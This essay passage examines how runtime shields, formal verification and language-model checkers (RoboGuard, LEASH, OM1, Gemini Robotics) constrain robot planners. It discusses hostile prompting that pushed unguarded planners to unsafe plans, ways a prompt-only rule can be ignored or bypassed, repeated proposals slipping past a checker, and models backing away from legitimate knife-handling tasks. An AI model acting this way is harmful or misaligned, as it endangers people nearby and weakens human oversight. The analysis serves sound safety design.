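If both inputs are 1, a theorem prover that can do arithmetic will derive y = 0.4, the same value the neuron outputs. A network with a million such neurons needs two million of these axioms. Given enough time, the prover could work out the network's output for any input.

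But these axioms only mention x's and y's, while the ethical substrate needs statements about patients and drugs. Somebody would have to add an axiom of the form "if the camera's pixels and the network's outputs satisfy this formula, the robot is selling a drug". Nobody can write that formula by hand, which is why engineers train networks to recognise things in images.

The substrate also needs lists of what the module treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, but nothing in the weights is marked as a duty. Even if we stipulated that the module treats its highest-scoring action as obligatory, that action depends on the input, so a complete list would need an entry for every possible input. There are about 10^9,864 possible grey images of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades per pixel. A usable list would have to generalise, for example by stating that COLT treats relieving a patient's poverty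 as a duty. Somebody would have to discover that generalisation and show that it holds for untested inputs.

Even an honest vendor could get the description wrong. Suppose the start-up behind COLT tests it on 10,000 cases, sees no illegal recommendation, and lists illegal acts as forbidden in the description. At 95 percent confidence, 10,000 clean tests are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. If Illium's robots made a million recommendations a day, up to about 300 of them could be illegal. This estimate also assumes that Illium's patients resemble the test cases.

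### Checking the output instead

The layer can't approve an opaque network as software, because that requires a faithful description, which it can't get from the network. It can still approve the network's actions, because for that it needs only the network's output, such as a target speed or a joint angle. The network has to produce this output in a form that the motor controller can use, so a checker can use it too.

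In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha developed the Simplex architecture, which exploits this. He mainly wanted to let engineers upgrade complex control software without endangering the machine, but the method works just as well for a neural network. It has a complex controller that performs well but nobody has verified, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. The switch lets the complex controller run as long as the simple one could still take over and keep the machine safe.

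The standard example is a rod balanced upright on a moving cart. The simple controller can recover the balance if the rod leans a little, but not if it leans a lot. Engineers therefore calculate in advance a region of states from which recovery is certain. If x is a list of four measurements (the cart's position and speed, and the rod's angle and rate of rotation), the region typically has the form

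xᵀPx ≤ 1,

where P is a table of numbers that the engineers derive from the simple controller and the physics of the cart. They choose P so that the value on the left always falls while the simple controller is in charge. The switch only has to calculate this one value and hand over control before it exceeds 1. It doesn't need any information about how the complex controller makes its decisions.

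Engineers now call this kind of arrangement runtime assurance. A well-known example is the system that keeps American F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. The unverified controller in this case is usually the pilot, whose brain is at least as hard to interpret as a neural network. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and takes over at the last moment when a recovery manoeuvre would still work. The US Air Force credits it with saving several pilots.

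### How to compute a shield

A shield checks the output of a learned controller and blocks or replaces actions that break a formal rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) developed the idea for programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. Such a program normally has to make mistakes to learn, and on a real robot some of those mistakes could injure people. A shield prevents them both during and after training.

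A shield can be placed before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it replaces the chosen action only if that action is unsafe. Either way, the shield interferes as little as possible, so the learner can still find the best safe strategy.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff. Blocking the car's next action at the edge is useless, because it can no longer stop. The shield therefore has to rule out every state from which the fall is unavoidable. Software finds those states by treating the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. It starts with the set of all states in which the car hasn't fallen, then repeatedly removes any state from which the environment can force the car out of the set whatever the controller does. When there are no more states to remove, the controller can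 stay safe for ever from any state left in the set.

A small version shows the result. A car on a grid moves a whole number of squares per turn, and at the start of each turn it may raise or lower its speed by one or keep it the same. A car with speed 3 that brakes as hard as it can will move 2 squares, then 1, then none, so it needs 3 free squares. At speed 4 it needs 6. Now let the car have speed 3 and 6 free squares ahead:

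| Action | Squares left afterwards | Squares needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 4 | 2 | 6 | Blocks it |
| Stay at 3 | 3 | 3 | Allows it |
| Slow down to 2 | 4 | 1 | Allows it |

Speeding up wouldn't take the car over the cliff on this turn, but it would make the fall certain on the next.

How hard a shield is to compute depends on the rule and on a simplified model of the environment, not on the size of the learner, so a network with a billion weights is no harder to shield than one with a hundred. This is a big advantage over any method that has to analyse the network itself. Alshiekh and colleagues do need the model to be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment might do. If ice can carry the car one square further than expected and the model leaves out ice, the shield will allow fatal actions.

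Newer tools make the model easier to obtain, at least in simulation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model automatically, so the user never has to write or even look at it, and computes the shield once, before training begins. In one test, an agent had to cross a slippery grid without sliding into lava. In another, it had to avoid an opponent, and the shield assumed the worst about the opponent's moves. Generating the model automatically requires the environment to be a program whose rules other software can translate, and a real nursing home is not such a program.

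### Stopping before the wall

A real robot's shield can still be very simple if the rule is about distance. Let a care robot drive towards a wall at speed v. It takes t seconds to react, and then slows down by a metres per second every second. It stops after

d_stop = vt + v²/(2a).

At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the robot travels 0.30 metres before the brakes act and 0.56 metres while braking, or about 0.86 metres in total.

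When the learned planner sends the command "drive at 1.5 metres per second", the shield compares this distance with the reading from the robot's distance sensor. If the reading can be too long by as much as e, the shield should allow the command only if

d_reading − e ≥ d_stop.

With a perfect sensor, the robot may drive at this speed whenever the wall is at least 0.86 metres away. If the sensor can be off by up to 0.2 metres, the reading has to be at least 1.06 metres.

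Leaving out the sensor's error can lead to a faster collision than one might expect. If the sensor reads 1.0 metre but the wall is 0.8 metres away, the shield allows the command. The robot needs only about 6 centimetres more to stop, but it hits the wall at 0.5 metres per second, a third of its original speed, because a braking robot loses much of its speed in the last few centimetres.

The shield can also lower the speed instead of refusing the command. Solving the inequality for v gives the highest safe speed:

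v_max = √(a²t² + 2a(d_reading − e)) − at

| Sensor reading | Highest speed with a perfect sensor | Highest speed with an error of up to 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 2.46 m/s | 2.31 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.64 m/s | 1.43 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.07 m/s | 0.77 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0.58 m/s | 0 |

A programmer could verify this shield in an afternoon, however strange the planner is, but its guarantee holds only if the assumed numbers are right. On a wet floor the brakes might manage only 1 m/s², and the robot would need 1.43 metres to stop. The designers could always assume a wet floor, but that would slow the robot on dry days. The shield also has to allow for people, who move while the robot is braking. The robot takes 0.95 seconds to stop, and a resident walking towards it at 1 metre per second covers 0.95 metres in that time. When this is added to the stopping distance on a dry floor and the sensor error,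 the shield needs about 2 metres of clearance.

The last row of the table is a problem for a care robot, which can't do its job without getting close to people and touching them. Industrial robots have a similar problem when they share a workspace with people. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, was last revised in 2025 and covers both closeness and contact. A robot can slow down or stop as a person approaches, using a distance calculated from much the same terms as the one above. Alternatively, it may touch the person if the force and pressure stay below the limits for that part of the body. Manufacturers commonly put these functions in a safety controller separate from the computer that plans the robot's movements. The controller typically has two processors that do the same calculation, and it stops the robot if their results differ.

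Such a controller works the same way whether or not the planning software is learned. This is probably the best practical evidence that a small layer can constrain an opaque component. However, the standard doesn't cover service robots such as those in a nursing home, and its functions deal with quantities such as speed, distance and force.

Many ethical rules require information that the shield may have to get from another learned component. To enforce "Do not give this resident another resident's pills", the shield has to identify the person in front of the robot, and the component that recognises faces is probably a neural network. That network then becomes part of the trusted computing base. The shield can't treat it as a black box, because it relies on the network's output.

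### Proving things about the network itself

Researchers have therefore tried to verify neural networks directly, by proving that the output meets a given condition for every input in a given range. Testing can't prove this, since there are always untested inputs between the tested ones.

The basic method is easiest to follow on a tiny network. Its input x lies between 0 and 1, and it has two neurons:

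h₁ = max(0, x − 0.5) and h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − x).

The output y = h₁ + h₂ sets the force of a gripper, and the designer wants a proof that y never exceeds 0.6. The verifier first finds that each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.5, so y is at most 1. This bound is too loose to prove the limit, because it doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons can't both be at their maximum. The verifier therefore splits the input range at x = 0.5. If x is at most 0.5, h₁ is zero, and if x is at least 0.5, h₂ is zero. In both cases y is at most 0.5. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 0.6.

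But a larger network may need a huge number of splits. Each neuron of this type is either on or off, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks of that size in 2017, in the work that made the field widely known. The networks belonged to ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. One of the conditions was that the network must not report that the way is clear if another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one.

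These 45 small networks are still a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each of the 186 checks.

The competition also includes much larger networks, up to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 percent. It proved the condition in 1,982 cases and found an input that broke it in 1,182. The main track has grown from 16 groups a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

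This is impressive progress, but the 94 percent makes the field look more capable than it is. Participants propose the problems and vote on which ones enter the main track, and each problem has to fit within a time limit. One of the organisers entered a deliberately basic tool for comparison, and it solved 46 percent of the problems. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

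The conditions are often very narrow. In one group of problems, a network recognises objects in a room from a robot's camera, and the verifier has to prove that the network's answer stays the same if the camera moves slightly, for instance by a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot driving at 1.5 metres per second covers that distance in about 7 millionths of a second.

Training a network to be easier to verify makes it less accurate. On a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, one such network classified 84 percent correctly. For 66 percent, the verifier could prove that no change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in any pixel would make the answer wrong. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design classified only 57 percent correctly, and the verifier could guarantee 35 percent. An accuracy of 57 percent would be too low for a care robot that has to recognise its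 residents, even with such guarantees.

Another benchmark links camera pictures to physical distance by joining two networks. The first generates a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the second estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier then has to prove that the estimate is close to the chosen distance. Such a proof would provide the limit on e that the stopping-distance shield needs. But it covers only pictures that the first network can generate, so it doesn't apply in fog if that network never learned to generate vehicles in fog.

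The benchmark closest to an ethical rule concerns chatbots. One of its two networks should detect when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. The other deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A small network then classifies the list, and the verifier checks that network for every list in a box around each sentence. The box contains the rewordings that the researchers generated. A user may choose a wording whose numbers fall outside every box, and the proof does not cover that case. The verified network has only one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and the language model that produces its input is unverified.

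The verifiers can make mistakes too. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed violation. The winner did so once, and an early version of a new tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug. Claude Code, an AI system, wrote most of the second-place tool over two months. That tool had no recorded errors, though it may still have bugs. Ladner and colleagues want the tools eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check, like the proof that accompanied the request to give the evening pills.

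### The argument over provably safe AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, want guarantees of this kind for AI in general. In 2023 they argued that powerful computers should run an AI program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules. This is proof-carrying code on a very large scale, and it resembles the Ethical Substrate Requirement because the hardware and operating system would do the checking. In one of their examples, terrorists who tried to use AI to design, manufacture and spread a virus would fail at every stage, because the design program, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each need a proof of safety before they would work. They hope that AI systems will be able to convert what a neural network has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. They admit that this might take an AI so advanced that it would arrive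 too late to help.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The care robot's shield is a small version of this scheme. Its world model is the braking formula with its limits on reaction time, braking and sensor error. Its specification is that the robot doesn't hit the wall, and its verifier could be a person doing school algebra.

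*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the scheme, names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critics. Dickson's main objection is that a proof is about symbols, and nobody has symbols that describe the physical world well enough. He points out that the Perseverance rover's engineers could use formal methods to show that the design of its landing system was free of certain errors, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely on Mars. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine is safe would require predicting what a new virus does to a human body. Dickson notes that simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was an achievement in 2022. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he compares the biology needed for such a proof to a thousand years of progress.

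Dickson also asks how a buyer could tell that the machine in front of them matches the one described in the proof. Remote attestation can verify this for a robot's software, but not for physical changes such as brake pads that have worn down since the engineers measured them.

One reply is that Dickson sets the standard too high. Agustín Martínez Suñe points out that the specification may include probabilities, so the scheme doesn't require a failure rate of zero. This is a fair correction. In the stopping-distance example, if the sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, about one reading in 44 will be too long by more than 0.2 metres. A designer could state that risk and choose a larger margin. But the probability also has to come from a model, so allowing probabilities weakens the guarantee and leaves the world just as hard to describe.

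Defenders also reply that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable instead of verifying existing ones. The seL4 kernel shows how much this helps with software. It also helps with some physical risks. If a designer chooses a slow robot with strong brakes and a soft bumper, its world model needs very few numbers. But engineers can't redesign the residents, so this approach doesn't work for them.

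A conservative model is meant to handle what can't be predicted. It may include events that never happen, but it must include every event that could. For a wet floor, this makes the robot somewhat slower. Human behaviour is a much bigger problem, as a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggested by asking the scheme's defenders how they would produce such a model of human psychology. A resident who receives a packet of painkillers might take them, hoard them, sell them or give them to a friend. If the model includes all these possibilities, it can't rule out harm from any delivery, so the shield would block every one, but if it leaves some out, it no longer supports a guarantee.

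The critics therefore seem right about rules like the ban on drug dealing, but their objection is weak when applied to rules about speed and distance, where conservative models are easy to build and engineers have used them for decades. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought most of the programme was in its infancy or didn't really work, but its plans for more secure software were worth saving. For a robot, that would mean a verified kernel and a verified shield around an unverified planner.

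Monitoring a robot while it runs is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only as long as the model is right, and the robot can sometimes check the model. Another commenter there overlooked this, approving of monitoring an AI but objecting that a real guarantee would make it pointless. Every time the robot brakes, it can measure its deceleration. If it manages only 1 m/s² instead of 2, the shield can put the new number into its formula and lower the speed limit before the robot reaches the next wall. The robot can't make a similar measurement for the painkillers, since it has usually left the room by the time the resident decides what to do with them.

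## Can a learned model be the checker?

The stopping-distance shield is easy to verify because its rule concerns only speed and distance. A checker that has to stop a drug sale or notice that a patient is distressed must interpret pictures, speech and circumstances, and only learned models do this reasonably well. Nobody can verify such a model in the way the seL4 team verified its kernel, so the designers of an ethical layer have to choose between a checker they can verify and one that can recognise a drug sale.

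A simple checker that gets its facts from a learned component doesn't remove the problem, because, as Briggs argued, even a perfect reasoner goes wrong when its facts are false.

Many robots now plan their actions with a language model or a vision-language model, which also accepts images. Several groups have used the same kind of model to check actions. Their systems differ mainly in what happens after the check.

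### Rules that are only text

The easiest method is to write the rules in English and put them at the start of the model's prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Researchers at Google DeepMind call such a list a robot constitution. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that in 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics into a machine because the laws were in English. Language models have removed that obstacle because they can process rules written in English.

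The DeepMind group had models write most of the rules:

1. A vision-language model looks at a photograph of an ordinary home or office and suggests a hazard to add, such as a small child next to the robot.
2. An image generator adds the hazard to the picture.
3. The first model writes instructions that would have good, neutral or bad results in this scene, and rules against the bad ones.
4. In the most successful version, software goes through the rules and adds each one to the constitution unless it repeats or conflicts with a rule already there.

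Another process searches for situations where a rule gives the wrong result, then amends the rule. For example, a law that a robot may not injure a human being would forbid life-saving surgery, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. The process repeats until the model finds no more counterexamples, though some may still exist.

The group tested the constitutions with the ASIMOV benchmark, which it built to measure how often a model agrees with people about whether an instruction is undesirable. Some of the questions come from injury reports by about 100 American hospitals. The benchmark contains almost three million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140. One generated constitution scored 68.7 percent before amendment and 80.6 percent after. The best scored 84.3 percent, higher than any constitution written by people or using no constitution.

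With a score of 84.3 percent, the model still disagreed with the human label on nearly one instruction in six. The score combines false alarms and missed dangers, so it doesn't show how many dangerous instructions the model missed. The models are from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

When a constitution is in the planner's prompt, the same model reads the rules and chooses the action, so nothing blocks a bad choice, even if the constitution is perfect. Sermanet and colleagues propose a "safety brain", a physically separate module that would check every instruction on its way to the robot's body. They didn't build it, apart from some secondary checks against the constitution, and they warn that their constitutions aren't intended for uses that require safety guarantees.

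The robotics company OpenMind makes a stronger claim for its software, OM1. Its chief executive wrote in Fortune (2025) that its robots download "immutable guardrails" at boot from the Ethereum blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. *Asimov Governance*, OpenMind's documentation for this feature, says that the software fetches the text of the rules and inserts it into the prompts of the language models that choose the robot's actions. Although the guardrails sound like the immutable substrate in Bringsjord and Giancola's slides, the documentation describes no step that checks actions against the rules and blocks those that break them.

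So only the stored text is immutable, and a robot can still disobey it. One rule requires the robot to stay at least 50 centimetres from people unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. A programmer could enforce that distance with a sensor and a few lines of code, but in OM1 the rule is only a sentence in a prompt. If the download fails, the function that fetches the rules returns nothing, and the documentation includes no instruction for the robot to stay still in that case. Because the software is open source, the owner can also remove the download.

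OpenMind's method does make the rules public. *A Paragraph is All It Takes* (2024), the company's paper, argues that everyone who deals with a robot should have access to its rules. Such access would answer part of Stallman's objection to secret control.

### A model that writes constraints for a formal checker

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe, adds the missing enforcement. It uses one language model to plan and another to interpret the safety rules, and leaves the final comparison to ordinary software. Suppose a wheeled robot in the nursing home has the general rule "avoid hazardous areas". RoboGuard would work like this:

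1. The guard model receives the rule, a list of the commands the robot accepts, and the robot's current world model, which is a map of rooms, objects and people.
2. The map shows a chemical spill in room 2. The guard model reasons step by step and writes the constraint □¬goto(room_2), where □ means "at all times".
3. It does the same for every other rule, and the software joins the results into one formula, φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ.
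4. The software turns φ_safe into an automaton, much like the one for soiled linen, and runs the planner's proposal through it.
5. If the proposal satisfies the formula, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the software substitutes behaviour that satisfies the formula.

The formulas are written in linear temporal logic, which adds time operators to the ordinary logical connectives. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the software always produces a plan that satisfies φ_safe, whatever the planner outputs.

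The theorem doesn't guarantee that φ_safe is the right formula. If the map leaves out the spill, the guard model writes no constraint and the robot drives into room 2, even though the theorem still holds. In the tests, the failures came from the guard model writing the wrong constraints. Some tests, for instance, required it to treat a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool.

The guard model never receives the user's words, so a user can't influence it directly by rewording a request. The group tested seven kinds of harmful task, each worded ten ways, in simulated indoor and outdoor settings. Under the most effective hostile prompting, the unguarded planner produced unsafe plans in 92.3 percent of trials, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3 percent. The rate rose to 5.2 percent when testers had access to the guard's internal state. The robot still completed all its safe tasks.

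In one set of simulated offices, removing step-by-step reasoning raised the failure rate from 4.3 to 12.8 percent. On a real wheeled robot with the guard in place, none of 35 harmful requests succeeded. That is encouraging, but with only 35 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 8 percent at 95 percent confidence.

### A model that scores every action

Some hazards are hard to express as a constraint on a list of commands. For example, a robot arm can carry a phone along a collision-free path and drop it into a bowl of water. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a model the camera images and has it judge the action itself.

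In their system, the planner has no standing permission to move the robot. It needs a separate approval at up to three gates:

- The task gate reviews the instruction before planning begins and can end the task.
- The action gate reviews each movement or skill that the planner proposes.
- The commit gate pauses a long skill just before the robot opens its gripper or pours something.

Each gate uses a decision model, a fast model that outputs a score for a fixed question instead of writing text. The gate allows the action only if the safety score s, from 0 to 1, is above a threshold τ. Zhu and colleagues first tried GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, as the judge, but it took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needs ten or more checks. With the decision model they chose, Jev, the whole system added 1.66 percent to the average task time for two of the planners.

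The group tested LEASH on 92 simulated tasks, three times each. "Harm" includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over somebody's hand.

| Planner | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without LEASH | Safe success with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0.0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
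| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

These are large improvements on current models, and the robots became more useful as well as safer. But the gates account for only part of the improvement, because LEASH also gives the planner the safety policy that the gates apply. In simulation, the task gate blocked about half of the unsafe goals, and the planner refused the rest by itself. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure the two effects separately, because that would have required thousands more runs.

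LEASH also helped least with weak planners, which need a checker most, because they propose more unsafe actions and some of those pass the gates. On a real robot arm, the planner Grok 4.7 caused harm in 10 of 13 tasks without LEASH and in 5 of 13 with it. Some of this harm came from unsteady movement, such as striking the table, which calls for limits on force and speed rather than better judgement. With LEASH, the four other models tested on the arm caused no harm in 13 tasks each, though any one of them could still have a true harm rate of about 20 percent.

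Two of the tasks on the arm involved a blade near a person: moving a cleaver around a hand and handing over a small knife. None of those four models safely completed either one. They usually kept away or declined. This may be wise with a cleaver, but a care robot can't do its job if it backs away whenever a hand is nearby.

### Judgements of meaning above, physical limits below

Google DeepMind divides the work by the kind of danger. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on the company's robot models, describes a model that reasons about what is safe in a situation, with separate low-level systems handling dangers such as collisions. When it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, the company again described combining traditional physical safety measures with safeguards in the AI (Google DeepMind, 2026).

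Tests of language models give a good reason to keep physical limits out of the prompt. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues) presents a second version of the ASIMOV benchmark, which includes limits that depend on the robot's body, such as the heaviest object it can lift. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, every major model in that test broke such limits at least 30 percent of the time. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now about a year old. Whichever model the robot uses, a shield or an industrial safety controller can enforce a weight or speed limit on every command without understanding why the limit exists.

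In Gemini Robotics 2, a reasoning model called ER 2 directs another model that produces the robot's movements. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether such a model enforces constraints, watches its surroundings and asks people for clarification when it should. However, the survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks for timely intervention don't measure the full delay on a real robot.

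The delay in sending a command from a cloud server to a robot could cause a collision. Parada (2026) introduced one robot model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* in November, and UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that it runs on cloud servers. If an order to stop took half a second to arrive, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel another 75 centimetres before it began to brake. A collision check therefore has to run on the robot.

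NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe* reports that in Google's own tests, Gemini Robotics 2.5 safely completed 33 percent more tasks around obstacles and 43 percent more around people. These figures measure improvement and don't show how often the model still fails. Google also tested whether its models resist requests for dangerous actions. UA.News gives a score of 98.8 percent, up from 73.5, while kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* gives 99.5 percent, up from 82, which would still let one request in 200 through.

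Compared as reference monitors, the systems look like this:

| System | Part that has to be trusted | Evidence | How a bad action could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution in a prompt | The planner | Agreement with human labels | The planner disregards a rule |
| OM1 | The planner | Public record of the rules' text | The planner disregards a rule, or the rules don't load |
| RoboGuard | Guard model, world model and formal software | Proof of enforcement, tests of the constraints | The model writes a wrong constraint, or the map is wrong |
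| LEASH | Decision model, cameras and the code that blocks actions | Tests | The model gives a wrong score, or the danger arises in the middle of a long skill |
| Gemini Robotics | Reasoning model, plus separate physical safety systems | Google's tests | The model misjudges a danger that isn't physical |

None of these systems provides complete mediation by itself. A learned governor, like any other, needs a kernel to prevent the robot's software from bypassing it.

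### When two checkers miss the same plan

A learned checker can be useful without being perfect if it makes different mistakes from the rest of the system. Suppose two checkers each miss 5 percent of harmful plans, and the robot acts only if both approve. Out of 1,000 harmful plans, the first checker misses 50. If the second checker's mistakes are independent of the first's, it misses 5 percent of those 50, so the pair misses 2.5 plans on average, or 0.25 percent. But if both checkers miss exactly the same plans, the pair misses all 50, as many as one checker would alone.

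Most real pairs will be somewhere in between. If p is the miss rate of each checker and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Correlation ρ | Harmful plans that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% |

A correlation of only 0.1 nearly triples the failures. Independence is also hard to achieve on purpose. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Language models have more in common than those programmers did, since their makers train them on much of the same text.

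RoboGuard's planner and guard were both GPT-4o, and both used the same world model. Hiding the user's words from the guard removes one cause of shared mistakes, but an object missing from the world model is missing for both. In LEASH, the planner and the gates share cameras and a safety policy. Zhu and colleagues compared Jev with a decision model from OpenAI, the maker of three of their planners. With GPT-6 Astra as the planner, OpenAI's decision model allowed harm in one of 276 runs (0.36 percent) and Jev in none. This result is consistent with models from the same company sharing blind spots, but the difference is only one run.

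Designers can measure the joint error rate by running both checkers on the same harmful plans. To show with 95 percent confidence that a pair misses no more than 0.25 percent of harmful plans, they would need to test about 1,200 with no joint misses. The plans would also have to resemble the ones the robot will meet.

Repeated attempts are another problem. After a refusal, LEASH's planner proposes something else, which is sensible when the first proposal was a mistake. But if a planner kept proposing harmful actions, and a checker had an independent 5 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one of 20 proposals got through would be about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). The layer should therefore count refusals and call a person after the first few.

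### Situations nobody foresaw

The best argument for a learned checker is that it can respond to situations no rule-writer thought of. If COLT invented an addictive drug that no law covers, a language model would quite likely classify selling it to recovering addicts as harmful. It could then refuse the sale without refusing every other action the rules don't mention.

Learned checkers also come with measured error rates. People who write ethical rules by hand seldom test them on thousands of cases, so the rules' failure rate is usually unknown. Designers can at least compare RoboGuard's 2.3 percent with another system's rate.

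But a measured rate applies only to conditions like those in the test. The research group Robocurve found that robots exceeded its accepted level of risk in 27 percent of trials, according to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*. When the researchers blurred the camera images, the figure rose to 88 percent. These trials tested the robots' behaviour, not a separate checker, but a checker that used the same cameras would have to judge the same blurred images. In a nursing home, steam in a bathroom could blur the images for both the planner and the checker, making them more likely to err at the same time.

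A robot can use a learned checker without relying on it for a guarantee if the checker can only veto actions. Suppose every action needs approval from both a verified shield and the learned model. The robot can then take only actions that the shield allows, so the shield's limits on speed and force hold even if the model is always wrong. If the model could also approve actions that the shield rejects, those limits would no longer be guaranteed.

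Vetoes can also cause harm. Suppose the care robot makes 10,000 plans a week, one of them harmful, and the learned checker wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. The staff would face about 100 false alarms for every real danger, and they would probably soon start approving everything. A veto can also stop the robot from helping someone who has fallen, so calling a nurse should never depend on the model's approval.

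A learned model can therefore be a useful extra check, but it can't replace the small mechanism Anderson had in mind. For a rule like the ban on drug dealing, no verified shield exists to fall back on, so protection would be only as good as the model's judgement.

### European law on safety components that learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation treats some learned components as high-risk. According to the European Parliament's summary, an outside body must assess six categories of product, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists this category among the AI-related additions to the older directive's high-risk list. A company like Illium's robot supplier could not certify such a component on its own.

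It is less clear whether the category includes a model that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory. One could argue that a fixed network doesn't evolve, but the consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) argues that its behaviour evolved during training, so most machine-learning components will probably have to meet the stricter requirements. This is one firm's interpretation, not a ruling, but the question matters here because a guard model like RoboGuard's doesn't learn while the robot is working.

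The category also covers only components that perform a safety function. A gate that stops a robot from carrying a knife over somebody's hand would plausibly qualify. A model that checks whether the robot is being honest or selling drugs probably would not, so the most distinctively ethical part of the layer might go without outside assessment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which replaces the 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. An assessor who examines a learned checker after that date will have test results but no proof like seL4's, and the regulation doesn't specify how many dangers a checker may miss.
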